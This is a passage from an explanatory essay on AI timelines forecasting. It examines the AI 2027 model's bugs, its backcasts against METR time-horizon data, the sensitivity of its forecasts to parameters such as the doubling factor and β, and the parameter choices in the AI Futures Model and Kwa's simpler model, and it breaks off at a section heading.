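The bug also distorted the backcast of time horizons, because the horizon curves are expressed in 2024 months. titotal converted past dates into 2024 months and calculated the horizon for each. With Jurkovic's central values, the superexponential curve did not match METR's measurements at all. The exponential curve came closer, though titotal didn't consider it a strong fit either. Most of the measurements would probably have fallen within the model's 80% range, but titotal objected that real data should not be "an edge case of your model".

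When the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise with Lifland's values, it got the same ranking. It also checked whether titotal's use of central values was unfair, since the actual forecast comes from many random draws. It took the runs that reached a superhuman coder in the median month and picked the one nearest the middle. The results looked much like the runs with central values. But the group found a noticeably better exponential backcast than titotal had, and suspects an error in titotal's version.

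The decent exponential backcast should have been a warning. The model's doubling time was 4.5 months, while METR's long-run figure was about seven. Halving the horizon every 4.5 months going backwards should badly undershoot the old measurements. The backcast avoided this only because the bug slowed down the simulated past, which left less time for halvings and roughly cancelled out the error from the short doubling time.

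A rough calculation for GPT-3 shows the effect. METR put its 80% horizon at two seconds. GPT-3 came out in June 2020, 58 months before the simulation starts in April 2025. Under the published formula those 58 months contain only about 44 months' worth of progress, and under the intended one about 59. Starting from 15 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and the same 60-month route for both curves, the backcasts are:

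| Curve | Published code | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 second | 0.1 seconds |
| Superexponential (d = 0.9) | 10 seconds | 4 seconds |

Before the fix, the exponential curve is off by a factor of two and the superexponential by a factor of five. After the fix, the exponential is off by a factor of almost twenty and the superexponential by a factor of two. In the AI Futures Project's own plots, the superexponential also fitted the record well after the fix, while the exponential fitted the three earliest points much worse but the points from 2024 onwards better.

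A change elsewhere in the model had therefore reversed which of the two growth curves backcast better, even though their doubling times had not changed. titotal had argued that the superexponential curve's poor backcast was a reason not to give it 40% of the probability. That argument no longer worked, but the change did not affect titotal's separate complaint that the curve lacked a good theoretical justification.

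The AI Futures Project says the new fit is "in significant part due to luck", because it had not tried the backcast before publishing and would have found the bug if it had. Lifland told the podcaster Daniel Filan that he set the doubling factor at 0.9, without any range of uncertainty, because that seemed roughly reasonable (Filan, 2026, *50*).

The match is somewhat stronger evidence than a fitted curve's would be, because nobody tuned the 0.9 factor to the old measurements. But it is not very surprising. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before it, the eight doublings before the 4.5-month one took 5.0, 5.6, 6.2, 6.9, 7.6, 8.5, 9.4 and 10.5 months, counting backwards. Their average is 7.4 months, close to METR's long-run figure. The forecasters knew that growth had been fast recently and slower over the whole period, and a curve that reflects both facts will tend to pass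 near the old points.

A doubling factor of 0.95 fits GPT-3 about as well as 0.9 does. The repaired backcast is about one second with 0.95 and four seconds with 0.9, so each is off by about a factor of two from the measured two seconds. But the curve takes twice as long to reach infinity with 0.95. The backcast is therefore some evidence that doublings used to take longer, but very little evidence that the factor is 0.9.

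Even the case against the exponential depends on which data points one trusts. The exponential does worst on the earliest points, which the AI Futures Project gives much less weight because METR measured them with a different kind of task. The group thinks GPT-3's 80% horizon should be about zero seconds. If that is right, the exponential's estimate of 0.1 seconds is at least as good as the superexponential's estimate of four seconds.

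titotal also plotted backcasts for the other version of the AI 2027 model, which starts from the date when AI tops out on RE-Bench. With Lifland's values that happens about 1.8 years into the forecast, when the horizon is around 2.5 hours and doubles every three months. Tracing an exponential back from there, the horizon passes 15 minutes about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had actually reached it. As titotal put it, AI progress seemed to freeze for two years and then carry on exactly as before.

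The AI Futures Project replied that the plot compared different quantities. This version of the model defines task length by how long top experts take, and METR's contractors were slower. Correcting for that would raise both curves by a factor of perhaps five. At three months per doubling, the correction would close about seven months of the gap, so the exponential would still fit poorly. The group expected a poor fit from a curve with such a short doubling time, and dropped RE-Bench from its next model.

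### An error that left no trace in the past

The repaired model still contained a serious mistake. It assumed that software would improve twice as fast for as long as AI doubled the speed of software research. In practice, researchers make the easier discoveries first, and each further improvement takes more work. In the interview with Filan, Lifland illustrated this with an AI that could make today's research a million times faster. If algorithms were already close to their limit, even this AI would make very little progress.

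The AI Futures Project described the interpolation bug in December 2025, when it launched the AI Futures Model. With central parameters and superexponential growth, the old time horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The group attributes about two of those five years to AI-assisted research having a smaller effect before that milestone in the new model. This is partly because the new model includes diminishing returns and partly because it uses lower multipliers for AI-assisted research. The bug explains only half of the reduction in multipliers. The other half is due to the old model's intended formula, which was also more optimistic than the new model.

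The backcast could not have revealed either problem, because the multiplier in the repaired model stays between 1 and 1.1 throughout the past. Diminishing returns determine what happens when AI makes research several times faster, and any reasonable rule for them gives nearly the same history when AI has sped research up by less than a tenth. Likewise, the intended formula and a more cautious one can give the same multipliers up to 1.1 but different ones between 1.1 and 8.5.

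This makes backcasts much better at finding some errors than others. titotal's backcast took little effort to run and exposed a bug that changed the forecast by nine months, because the bug produced values that everyone agreed were impossible. Once the output looked reasonable, the backcast was little further help in checking the part of the model that shortened the forecast most. That part describes a feedback loop that had barely begun by 2025, so a forecaster has to judge it by other means, such as evidence on how fast research gets harder.

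### The graph that did not come from the model

titotal also objected to a graph that many readers had taken as a check of the forecast against METR's data. A side note in AI 2027 used it to explain why a superhuman coder might arrive in early 2027. It showed a curve rising through METR's measurements and on into the future. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the scenario's final text, and Kokotajlo later shared versions with newer AI models added. Alexander said the results supported one of the group's predictions. Kokotajlo said they seemed consistent with superexponential growth, though he added that it was "way too early to call".

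The timelines model did not produce the curve, and titotal found no trace of it in the published code. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. One version showed 50% horizons, although the model forecasts only 80% horizons. The group also adjusted the curve when it added data points, whereas its simulations never make such adjustments. titotal worried that people would draw conclusions about the forecast from how well the curve fitted. Lifland compared the curve with simulation runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, the date in the scenario, and agreed that the curve was not representative.

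The spacing of the doublings was odd too. Each doubling should have taken 15% less time than the one before, but on the graph, going from eight seconds to 16 took about 18 months and going from 16 to 30 took about 12, a drop of a third. Well after titotal's critique, the AI Futures Project found another bug that probably explains this. The code had applied the 15% reduction to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead of each doubling of the horizon. Doubling a number's logarithm squares the number, so a horizon of 8, measured in seconds, would go to 64, then to 4,096 (a little over an hour), and then to about 194 days in three "doublings".

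The group apologised for the bug and for not labelling the graph clearly, but it thinks titotal exaggerated the problem's importance. It had meant the curve as a simplified picture of the scenario, and used 15% instead of 10% as a crude allowance for AI speeding up research. Lifland had planned to replace the curve with a real simulation run but ran out of time. The correctly calculated curve falls well within the range of the model's runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The published curve lies at the edge of that range, with horizons that are too long in 2025, but is back in line with the other curves by the start of 2027.

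The group argues from this that the graph understated the case for short timelines. The model's central run was lower in 2025 than the published curve, so new AI models that landed on the curve would have landed above the central run and looked like stronger evidence.

This is right about the direction, but evidence for short timelines is different from evidence for the model. Results above the central run would have shown that AI was improving faster than that run implied, but not that the model had the right curve. A reader would have seen a forecast that was too low. The group now says that the new results were only minor evidence, and that they mostly concerned how fast horizons were doubling, not whether the doubling time was getting shorter.

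The estimated doubling time for horizons also depended on the start date. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes at its release on August 7, 2025, up from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an increase of about 0.8 doublings. Counting from Sonnet's release on February 24 gives a doubling time of about seven months, in line with the long-run trend. The AI 2027 simulation instead started from Sonnet's 15 minutes on the date the group published its model, which it gives as April 1. From that date, the group calculates a doubling time of about four months, which would support the faster trend. But it counted 3.2 months between April 1 and August 7 instead of 4.2. The correct doubling time is 5.3 months, between the two trends.

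## When the forecast barely depends on the fitted parameter

An error of a month in the doubling time matters because the forecast date moves roughly in proportion to the doubling time. Other numbers in the AI 2027 model were just as rough, but the forecasters defended some of them differently, by arguing that the date comes out much the same whatever value one picks. This is a good defence if the claim is true. Suppose the data and sensible judgement allow any value between 2 and 5 for a parameter, and the model gives 2031 for every value in that range. Then choosing 3 because it is a round number does no harm, and a more careful fit would be wasted effort.

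The argument depends on how wide the parameter's range really is and how little the forecast changes across it, and forecasters have misjudged both.

### How errors in the parameters reach the forecast

For small errors there is a standard formula. Let g be the list of sensitivities, meaning how far the forecast moves per unit change in each parameter, and let Σ be the table of the parameters' variances and covariances. Then

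forecast variance ≈ gᵀΣg.

With two parameters this works out as

g₁²σ₁² + g₂²σ₂² + 2g₁g₂σ₁₂,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the parameters' standard errors and σ₁₂ is their covariance. The covariance is positive if overestimating one parameter tends to go with overestimating the other. A badly known parameter (large σ) does little damage if its g is close to zero. But g is calculated at particular values of all the other parameters, and it can change a lot when they do.

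The AI 2027 numbers show how much. Leave out the speedup from AI research help, and start from AI 2027's horizon of 15 minutes and first doubling of 4.5 months. Lifland's central threshold for a superhuman coder was ten work-years. At 2,000 hours a year that is 20,000 hours, or 16.3 doublings away. The geometric series then gives these waiting times:

| Doubling factor d | Months to ten work-years | Extra months if the start is halved | Extra months if the threshold is ten times higher |
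|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 27.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 36.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 73.3 | 4.5 | 14.9 |
| 1.1 | 167.5 | 21.3 | 79.2 |

The forecasters used only 0.9, 1 and 1.1, to which Lifland gave probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%.

Halving the starting value always adds exactly one doubling. The first doubling still takes 4.5 months, so the extra one comes at the end of the series, after a d below 1 has been shortening the doublings for years. The extra doubling takes 0.8 months if d is 0.9 and 4.5 months if d is 1.

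The same is true of the threshold, and this matters more because nobody knows what the threshold should be. Lifland's 80% range for it ran from one month to 1,200 years. Going from one end of that range to the other moves the arrival from 28 months to 41 if d is 0.9, and from 42 months to 104 if d is 1. A forecaster can reasonably say that the threshold hardly matters if they are sure that d is 0.9, but not if they think d could be 1.

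### Sloppy models

Biologists' models of the chemistry inside cells can contain dozens of reaction rates that are very hard to measure one by one. Gutenkunst and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 such models and found that the behaviour of every one depended strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on most of the others. Fitting all the parameters together fixes the few combinations that matter, so the predictions can be quite precise even when individual parameters remain uncertain by large factors. Transtrum and colleagues (2015) reviewed similar "sloppy" models in physics and other fields, and argued that this insensitivity to most parameter combinations partly explains why simple theories can describe complicated systems.

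A time horizon forecast, for example, depends on the starting horizon and the threshold only through their ratio. If METR had timed every task at half its true length, and the forecaster had set the threshold on the same faulty scale, the two errors would cancel. A forecaster can therefore know the ratio without knowing either true length.

But this only helps when the forecast depends on the same combinations as the data, which is much more likely for predictions that resemble the data than for an extrapolation several years beyond them. Take three curves that all pass through 15 minutes today, and choose each one's present doubling time so that the last eight doublings took 60 months in total:

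| d | Present doubling time (months) | Last eight doublings (months) | Next 16.3 doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 60 | 37 |
| 0.95 | 5.9 | 60 | 66 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 60 | 121 |

Over those five years the curves differ by at most a factor of about 1.8, well within the uncertainty of a typical METR measurement, but their forecasts range from three to ten years.

The spread is also wider than in the earlier table, where changing d from 0.9 to 1 doubled the wait. Here the wait more than triples, because of the covariance term in the formula. A fit to the past that overestimates d will also tend to overestimate the present doubling time, and both errors make the forecast later. Someone who tests the two parameters separately will miss this and report too narrow a range. Good measurements of the current doubling time would help separate the three curves, but as METR's record shows,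 estimates of it depend on which years the forecaster includes.

### A ceiling below the target

AI 2027 tested how much its forecast depended on one guessed number, the highest score that AI could reach on RE-Bench. It assumed that scores would follow an S-curve from zero to that ceiling, and counted the benchmark as saturated once AI reached 1.5. It drew the ceiling from a bell curve with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. It reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the saturation date by about half a year, and concluded that this didn't change the forecast much.

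titotal pointed out that 1.75 and 2.25 are both comfortably above the target. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never get to 1.5 at all. The equation for an S-curve shows how the trouble builds up. If U is the ceiling, k the growth rate and s today's score, the time needed to reach 1.5 is

(1/k) × [ln(1.5 ÷ (U − 1.5)) + ln((U − s) ÷ s)].

The first logarithm goes to infinity as U falls towards 1.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model on the benchmark at the time, scored about 0.6. Starting from there and keeping k fixed, the wait changes as follows:

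| Ceiling | Wait, compared with a ceiling of 2.0 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 12% shorter |
| 1.75 | 25% longer |
| 1.67 | 42% longer |
| 1.55 | about twice as long |
| 1.5 or lower | never |

A proper fit would re-estimate k for each ceiling, so the percentages would change, but the last row would not.

It is debatable whether 1.4 was a fair value to try. AI 2027 estimated that the best human on each task would average about 1.5, and it would be odd for AI to be permanently stuck just below that. A stronger objection is that the range tested also excluded 1.67, the average of METR's published ceiling estimates for the tasks, which AI 2027 had calculated a few lines earlier. AI 2027's own bell curve also gave a 2% chance of a ceiling below 1.5. The AI Futures Project replied that it had meant the remark to apply only to the values it tested, and has since added the words "within this range" to the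 forecast.

No choice of range would have fixed the second problem. titotal read the program and found that it didn't use the fitted S-curve, but instead used saturation dates that the forecasters had entered. The curve gave an 80% range of roughly early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland had entered September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic August 2025 to November 2026. The group says that the curve informed these dates and that it was reasonable to adjust them by judgement. That may be so, but changing the curve's ceiling had no effect on when the superhuman coder arrived in the simulation.

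### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

In a more extreme test reported by titotal, a Reddit user called mambo-12345 changed only the starting horizon in the AI 2027 simulation, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

Only the peak of the distribution stayed where it was. The median moved from the published 2027 to 2035. The unchanged peak looks absurd, and titotal treats it as a defect of the superexponential curve. The two curves in the simulation explain why the peak and median behaved differently. Going from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. Without AI speedups, the superexponential curve with a d of 0.9 then reaches ten work-years after 45 months instead of 37, and the exponential curve after 234 months instead of 73. The superexponential runs, a little under half of the total, kept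 the peak in place while the rest moved far into the future.

titotal gives a similar warning about the other version of the model, the one that starts from RE-Bench. Taking out the AI speedups leaves its peak in the same place but makes its median four years later. Anyone checking sensitivity by looking at where a chart is highest would have missed both effects.

The AI Futures Project accepts that the superexponential curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon is, but says the test is wrong to change the starting horizon alone. It expects doublings to get easier because AIs become more capable, so the doubling time should depend on the horizon, not the date. An AI with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier, slower part of the curve, so the forecaster should shift the whole curve to the right, so that the doubling time is 4.5 months when the horizon reaches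 15 minutes, whenever that is.

On the shifted curve, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would have a doubling time of 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years. A small change to the starting horizon has a milder but still noticeable effect. Halving it adds a five-month doubling at the beginning of the series instead of a 0.8-month doubling at the end. This makes the superexponential forecast slightly more sensitive to the starting horizon than the exponential one, which moves by 4.5 months.

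Which calculation is right depends on why the starting horizon is lower. If METR had overstated the length of every task by a factor of two, the observed doubling time would still be 4.5 months, and a forecaster who estimated the doubling time from the same record should lower only the starting horizon. If AI were less capable than people thought, the group's argument applies and the doubling time should be longer too. The reply is good, but it also means that the published forecast barely depended on the starting horizon for a bad reason. The program treated the starting horizon and the doubling time as unrelated, although the group thinks they are related.

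titotal had also complained that the simulation gave the starting horizon no uncertainty. The group answered that adding some wouldn't have a large impact, and here it is on safe ground. With a d of 0.9 or 1, an error of a factor of two in either direction moves the date by at most about five months under either rule, in a forecast whose 80% range covered more than a decade. With a d of 1.1 and a fixed doubling time, it can move the date by almost two years, but only a tenth of the runs use that value, too few to shift the median much.

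### How much the doubling factor matters

The strongest claim that the forecast barely depends on a parameter was about d. In a comment under titotal's critique, someone who appears to be one of the AI 2027 authors, though not Lifland, wrote that people seem to hate the superexponential "even though it doesn't really affect the bottom line that much". The commenter added that they could have avoided a lot of criticism by using a faster exponential and explaining in words why they expected progress to speed up.

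Some exponential will always give the same date as the original curve, but to cover 16.3 doublings in 36.9 months, it would need a constant doubling time of 2.3 months. That is shorter than any of the doubling times AI 2027's forecast cited, which were seven months for METR's whole record, 3.5 months from 2024 onwards and 2.5 months for another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Defending the exponential would therefore have taken much the same arguments as defending the curve it replaced.

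The parameter d matters less when fewer doublings remain. Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half leaves only ten, so changing d from 0.9 to 1 adds 16 months instead of 36. It matters even less in the RE-Bench version, which the AI 2027 team preferred. With Lifland's central values, the horizon in that version grows from about 2.5 hours to about 100, starting with a three-month doubling time. This takes 13 months with a d of 0.9 and 16 with a d of 1. The model then adds about two years for other obstacles, such as handling large codebases. If the commenter had this version in mind, the remark is roughly right.

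It is less accurate for the time horizon version. With central values and the AI speedups included, switching from superexponential to exponential growth moves that model's forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027, which fits the AI 2027 scenario, to September 2028, which does not.

In the next model, the AI Futures Model, d became one of the most important parameters. When the group released the model in December 2025, Kokotajlo reported that setting d to 1 and keeping his other parameters the same delayed his forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Also shortening the present doubling time to four months brought the date forward to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, says that d could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can determine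 d precisely, because time horizon is too poorly defined.

Judgement doesn't narrow it much either. For the new model, Lifland estimated how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for d. Comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. Over the whole distance in the first table, those values give 45 and 15 months. He settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 backcasts poorly.

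One option is to forecast something that depends less on d. This is partly why Lifland and colleagues now prefer coding uplift. They complain that disagreements about how superexponential the horizon trend is lead to "vastly different predictions", and expect this problem to be much smaller with uplift.

Their simplified uplift model shows why. Kokotajlo's central values are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 has to double only 4.2 times, from 1 to 19. That takes 21 months with a d of 1 and 18 months with a d of 0.9. The threshold isn't very important either, since raising it from 20 to 32, the value the full model implies, adds less than four months.

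The forecast still depends on a guess, though, which is now the first number, today's uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study that METR believes was biased downwards, as something like a lower bound. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 averaged 4. The wait is 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4. The change of method is still an improvement, because researchers can measure today's uplift with better studies, but they can't yet measure how long doublings will take at horizons of several years.

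### Changing more than one parameter at a time

Most of the tests so far are local sensitivity analyses. The forecaster sets every parameter to its central value, changes one, and records how the forecast changes. This method is quick and easy to understand, but it only describes the forecast near the central values. For example, the first table shows that someone who tested the threshold with d at 0.9 would wrongly call it unimportant.

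Global sensitivity analysis varies all the parameters over their whole ranges. A common method gives each parameter two scores. The first is the share of the forecast's variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned that parameter's true value. The second is the share that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned the true value of every other parameter. If a parameter matters only in combination with others, its first score can be near zero while its second is much larger. A parameter can safely be fixed at a convenient value only if its second score is close to zero.

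Kwa's simpler model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of AI research and development. Kwa tested its sensitivity with a method somewhere between local and global. For each value of one parameter, Kwa drew the other seven at random from their ranges and took the median date. The median date varied most with how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more efficient AI has to become to go from automating 50% of the work to 73%.

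Neither of these parameters is likely to push the median past 2036 on its own. The median is still 2034 when the first is near the top of its range, and the second moves it past 2036 only if the required gain in efficiency is more than 37-fold. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would need high values of both. A chart that shows one parameter at a time can therefore make a late date look less plausible than it is, particularly if whatever makes software hard to improve also makes the last tasks hard to automate. Kwa drew nearly all the parameters independently, so the simulation gives no extra weight to high values of both occurring together.

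In the same analysis, Kwa varied labour's share of research output from 12% to 35%, with computing power supplying the rest, and found little effect on the forecast date. Both inputs grow fast in the model, labour because of automation and computing power because companies keep buying chips, so giving less weight to one gives more weight to another fast-growing input. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the split would start to matter, and a forecaster who had fixed it at a convenient value would have to estimate it instead.

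Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, an interactive version of an earlier, larger model, offers both kinds of check. It summarises 10,000 runs with randomly drawn parameters, then repeats this with a more aggressive assumption about the computation needed to automate everything. A separate report ranks the parameters by importance, in an analysis Epoch AI calls superficial. The second set of runs is useful because it tests the range itself. Random draws include only values the forecaster allowed, so they can't reveal that the range was too narrow, as it was for the RE-Bench ceiling.

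Sensitivity also depends on which output is being forecast. Kwa's model doesn't separate coding skill from research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. Kwa considers this acceptable for predicting when AI will automate research but not for predicting how fast AI will improve afterwards, because superhuman research taste might speed up progress enormously. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the time needed to train a new AI before its improved software is useful. The group reports that this change made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely.

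A parameter can also affect the speed of later progress only by changing when that progress starts. Kwa noticed that raising d from 0.9 to 1 in the AI Futures Model lengthened the gap between the Automated Coder and superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four, although d is supposed to describe only the period before the Automated Coder. The group checked this by delaying the Automated Coder in two ways. With d at 0.99, the Automated Coder arrived in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. With d at its usual value and a longer present doubling time, the dates were December 2039 and February 2044. The gap was four years and two months both times, probably because computing power grows more slowly by 2040 in the model, so anything that delays the Automated Coder also slows the progress from there to superintelligence.

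### Checking a claim that a parameter doesn't matter

Before relying on a claim that a parameter barely affects the forecast, a forecaster should check that the program uses the parameter at all, and that the tested range includes every value that the data and reasonable people allow. The forecaster should take special care near values where the answer changes in kind, such as a ceiling equal to the target or a d of 1. The test should be repeated with the other important parameters at both ends of their ranges, moving together any that ought to change together. It should track the number that people will use, which is usually a median or a probability by some year, and seldom the peak of a chart.

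METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the present doubling time is four months and the threshold is again 20,000 hours, going from one end of that interval to the other moves the arrival date by about 15 months under exponential growth. With a d of 0.9, the date moves by 14 months if the whole curve shifts with the horizon, as the AI Futures Project recommends. It moves by only five months if the present doubling time is held fixed, so a forecaster who holds it fixed might underestimate how much the interval matters. The interval is wide enough to affect a choice between 2028 and 2029, though it makes little difference to whether an Automated Coder is forecast to arrive before 2040.

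None of this tests the model's equations, because every run uses the same ones. Testing them requires a different model. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of setting the requirement for an Automated Coder, based on time horizon, coding uplift and company revenue, gave him almost the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the parameters without calculating what they implied, which makes the agreement more informative. But one person made all the guesses, the group admits that it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views, and all three methods feed into the same simulation of AI research. Kwa's model is a more independent check because it leaves out time horizon and superexponential growth, and its median is still 2032. However, Kwa took many of its parameter values from other AI timelines models and from asking colleagues.

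## Setting the parameters of models with many parts

Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model simulate AI research itself, whereas a trend line summarises what that research has produced. So the models need numbers for how fast companies add chips and staff, how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before, and how much of the work AI can take over. METR's record of time horizons determines only a few of these. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its model's 33 parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

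### The equations for software progress

The model measures AI capability by effective compute,

E = C × S,

where C is training compute and S is the efficiency of the software. The group forecasts C separately and feeds it in. Software improves through research:

Ṡ = S^(1−β) × RE.

Here Ṡ is the rate at which software efficiency rises, RE is research effort, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is above zero, a fixed amount of effort yields smaller percentage gains as software gets better, whereas if β were zero, the percentage growth rate would stay constant.

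Research effort is the product of research taste and the rate at which a company runs experiments. That rate depends on coding labour and computing power for experiments, neither of which can fully replace the other. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding and surpasses more of the staff in research taste. Both changes raise research effort, which improves software and so raises effective compute again.

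### Getting β from past growth rates

Nobody can observe β directly, but past growth rates imply a value for it. Dividing the software equation by S gives the growth rate of software, g_S = RE × S^(−β). If that rate has been steady, research effort must have grown exactly as fast as S^β, which means that g_RE = β × g_S, or

β = g_RE ÷ g_S.

Kwa's research note for METR assumes that software efficiency grows fivefold a year, computing power 2.6-fold and human labour twofold. It combines labour (L) and computing power (C) into research effort as L^α × C^ζ. The middle of Kwa's ranges is about 0.21 for α and 0.69 for ζ. Research effort therefore grows at a rate g_RE of 0.21 × ln 2 + 0.69 × ln 2.6, or 0.80, and software efficiency at a rate g_S of ln 5, or 1.61. Dividing g_RE by g_S gives a β of 0.50, which means that each time software efficiency doubles, research effort must rise by about 41%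 to keep the same growth rate.

Changing the inputs changes β a good deal:

| Software growth per year | β if α + ζ = 0.8 | β if α + ζ = 0.9 | β if α + ζ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 5-fold | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 17-fold | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The last row is close to the assumptions in the AI Futures Model. Lifland has said that, in that model, GPT-5 had 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. This is about 45-fold growth a year. If computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, software accounts for the remaining growth of roughly 17-fold a year. His central value for β is about 0.32.

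Much of the gap between fivefold and 17-fold growth cancels when AI's effect is measured in time. If AI permanently doubles research effort, software efficiency eventually ends up 2^(1/β) times higher than it would have been, which is four times higher if β is 0.50 and twelve times higher if β is 0.28. A fourfold gain takes about ten months at fivefold growth a year, and a twelvefold gain also takes about ten months at 17-fold growth. The formula for this lead, ln 2 ÷ g_RE, does not include the software growth rate. Errors in g_RE, the growth rate of research effort, do not cancel, and the lead ranges from 12 months down to nine across the table's columns.

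The formula also assumes steady growth. If software's growth rate had been rising by 20% a year, β would be 0.39 instead of 0.50, because research effort would have more than offset the increase in difficulty. METR's record suggests that AI progress has sped up since 2024, so accelerating growth is a realistic possibility.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a related parameter, r, which behaves roughly like the inverse of β. Once AI has automated AI research, progress in that model speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so past growth rates don't show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

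### From release dates to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The group originally based this estimate on a simulated history in which AI gives researchers no help. That history assigned a level of effective compute to each release date, so the group could plot METR's horizons against effective compute instead of time. The group then fitted a curve with a doubling factor d and extended it to the horizon it thought an Automated Coder would need.

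GPT-4 and GPT-5 show roughly how this works. GPT-4's 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's was 214 minutes, a gain of 5.9 doublings. Effective compute rose 10,000-fold between them, so each doubling took a rise of about 4.7-fold. Lifland's threshold for an Automated Coder is an 80% horizon of 125 years (the model's website shows 130 because of rounding, according to a reply from the AI Futures Project). GPT-5's 80% horizon was 26 minutes, 19 doublings short of that. If every doubling keeps needing a 4.7-fold rise, an Automated Coder needs about eight trillion times GPT-5's effective compute. With Lifland's median d of 0.92, it needs about five million times as much. If effective compute grows 45-fold a year, it would reach the first amount in 2033 and the second in 2029.

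If effective compute always grew at the same rate, a chart against time would give the same two dates. The conversion matters when chip supplies slow down or AI speeds up research.

The remaining step is to set how quickly AI takes over coding on the way there. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve, which passes 100% at the Automated Coder's level of effective compute and levels off at 105%. The group also makes the curve match today's coding uplift. Lifland's central estimate in December 2025 was 1.8, meaning that AI helped as much as having 80% more software engineers would. Extra engineers get in each other's way, so the model takes roughly the square root of 1.8 to get the increase in speed, about 1.3.

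With the curve fixed at those two points, the value of d affects its predictions for the near future. Suppose, as a simplification, that uplift equals 1 ÷ (1 − the automated share). Uplift then rises from 1.8 at the end of 2025 to about 3.1 a year later if d is 0.92, or about 2.3 if d is 1. If the S-curve has the right shape, good measurements of uplift could therefore help choose between values of d that METR's record can't distinguish.

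The history without AI help also had a flaw. If AI was already speeding up research, effective compute was growing faster than in that history, so each doubling of the horizon took more effective compute than the group calculated. The simulation, which includes AI help, would then reach the Automated Coder too early. This made little difference in December 2025, when Lifland's central estimate was that AI sped up software research by 10%. The group changed the method in August 2026 because the approximation was getting worse.

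### Data, surveys and judgement

The model's parameters rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Parameter | Central value (Lifland) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Present doubling time of the horizon | 5.5 months, later 4.5 | METR's measurements, adjusted by judgement |
| β | about 0.32 | Past growth of software and research effort |
| Coding uplift today | 1.8 (December 2025) | Judgement, informed by trials and staff surveys |
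| Taste of a top researcher compared with a median one | 3.7, later 4 | Judgement, with a 12-person survey as a check on the curve's shape |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | 2.1, later 2.3 | How fast AI crossed the human range on other measures |
| Horizon needed for an Automated Coder | 125 years | Judgement |
| Doubling factor d | 0.92 | Judgement |
| Research speed with unlimited coding labour | 90% range of 2 to 201 times | Judgement |

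The forecasters have to make choices even for the rows with data, such as which years of METR's record to use. The last row is about a situation that no company has been in, so they have to imagine the answer.

Research taste has the least direct link to past data. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher, and that each standard deviation of skill multiplies that value by the same factor. When the group built the model, it had no long record of AI systems choosing experiments, so it assumed that research taste would improve about as quickly as AI had gone from ordinary to top human performance on a variety of other measures. Kwa doubts that the constant factor per standard deviation holds far outside the human range, where it implies that someone nine standard deviations above the median would have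 ideas about 50 times as good.

This parameter largely determines how fast progress goes after AI takes over research. If better taste were the only source of improvement, each doubling of research speed would take less time than the last whenever a doubling of effective compute raised taste by more than β doublings. Lifland's central values in December 2025 gave 0.25 doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute and a β of 0.32, so each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the last.

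By August 2026 the group had seen early results from P-Zero Research, an organisation that was testing research taste directly. Lifland raised his two taste parameters slightly. Scaling December's figure by each forecaster's August values, with β unchanged, gives:

| Forecaster | Improvement in AI's taste | Top researcher compared with median | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
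| Lifland, December | 2.1 | 3.7 | 21% longer |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 11% shorter |

Three people who work together and have seen the same evidence disagree about whether progress slows down or speeds up. Past data about other skills can't be expected to settle their disagreement.

### Kwa's eight parameters

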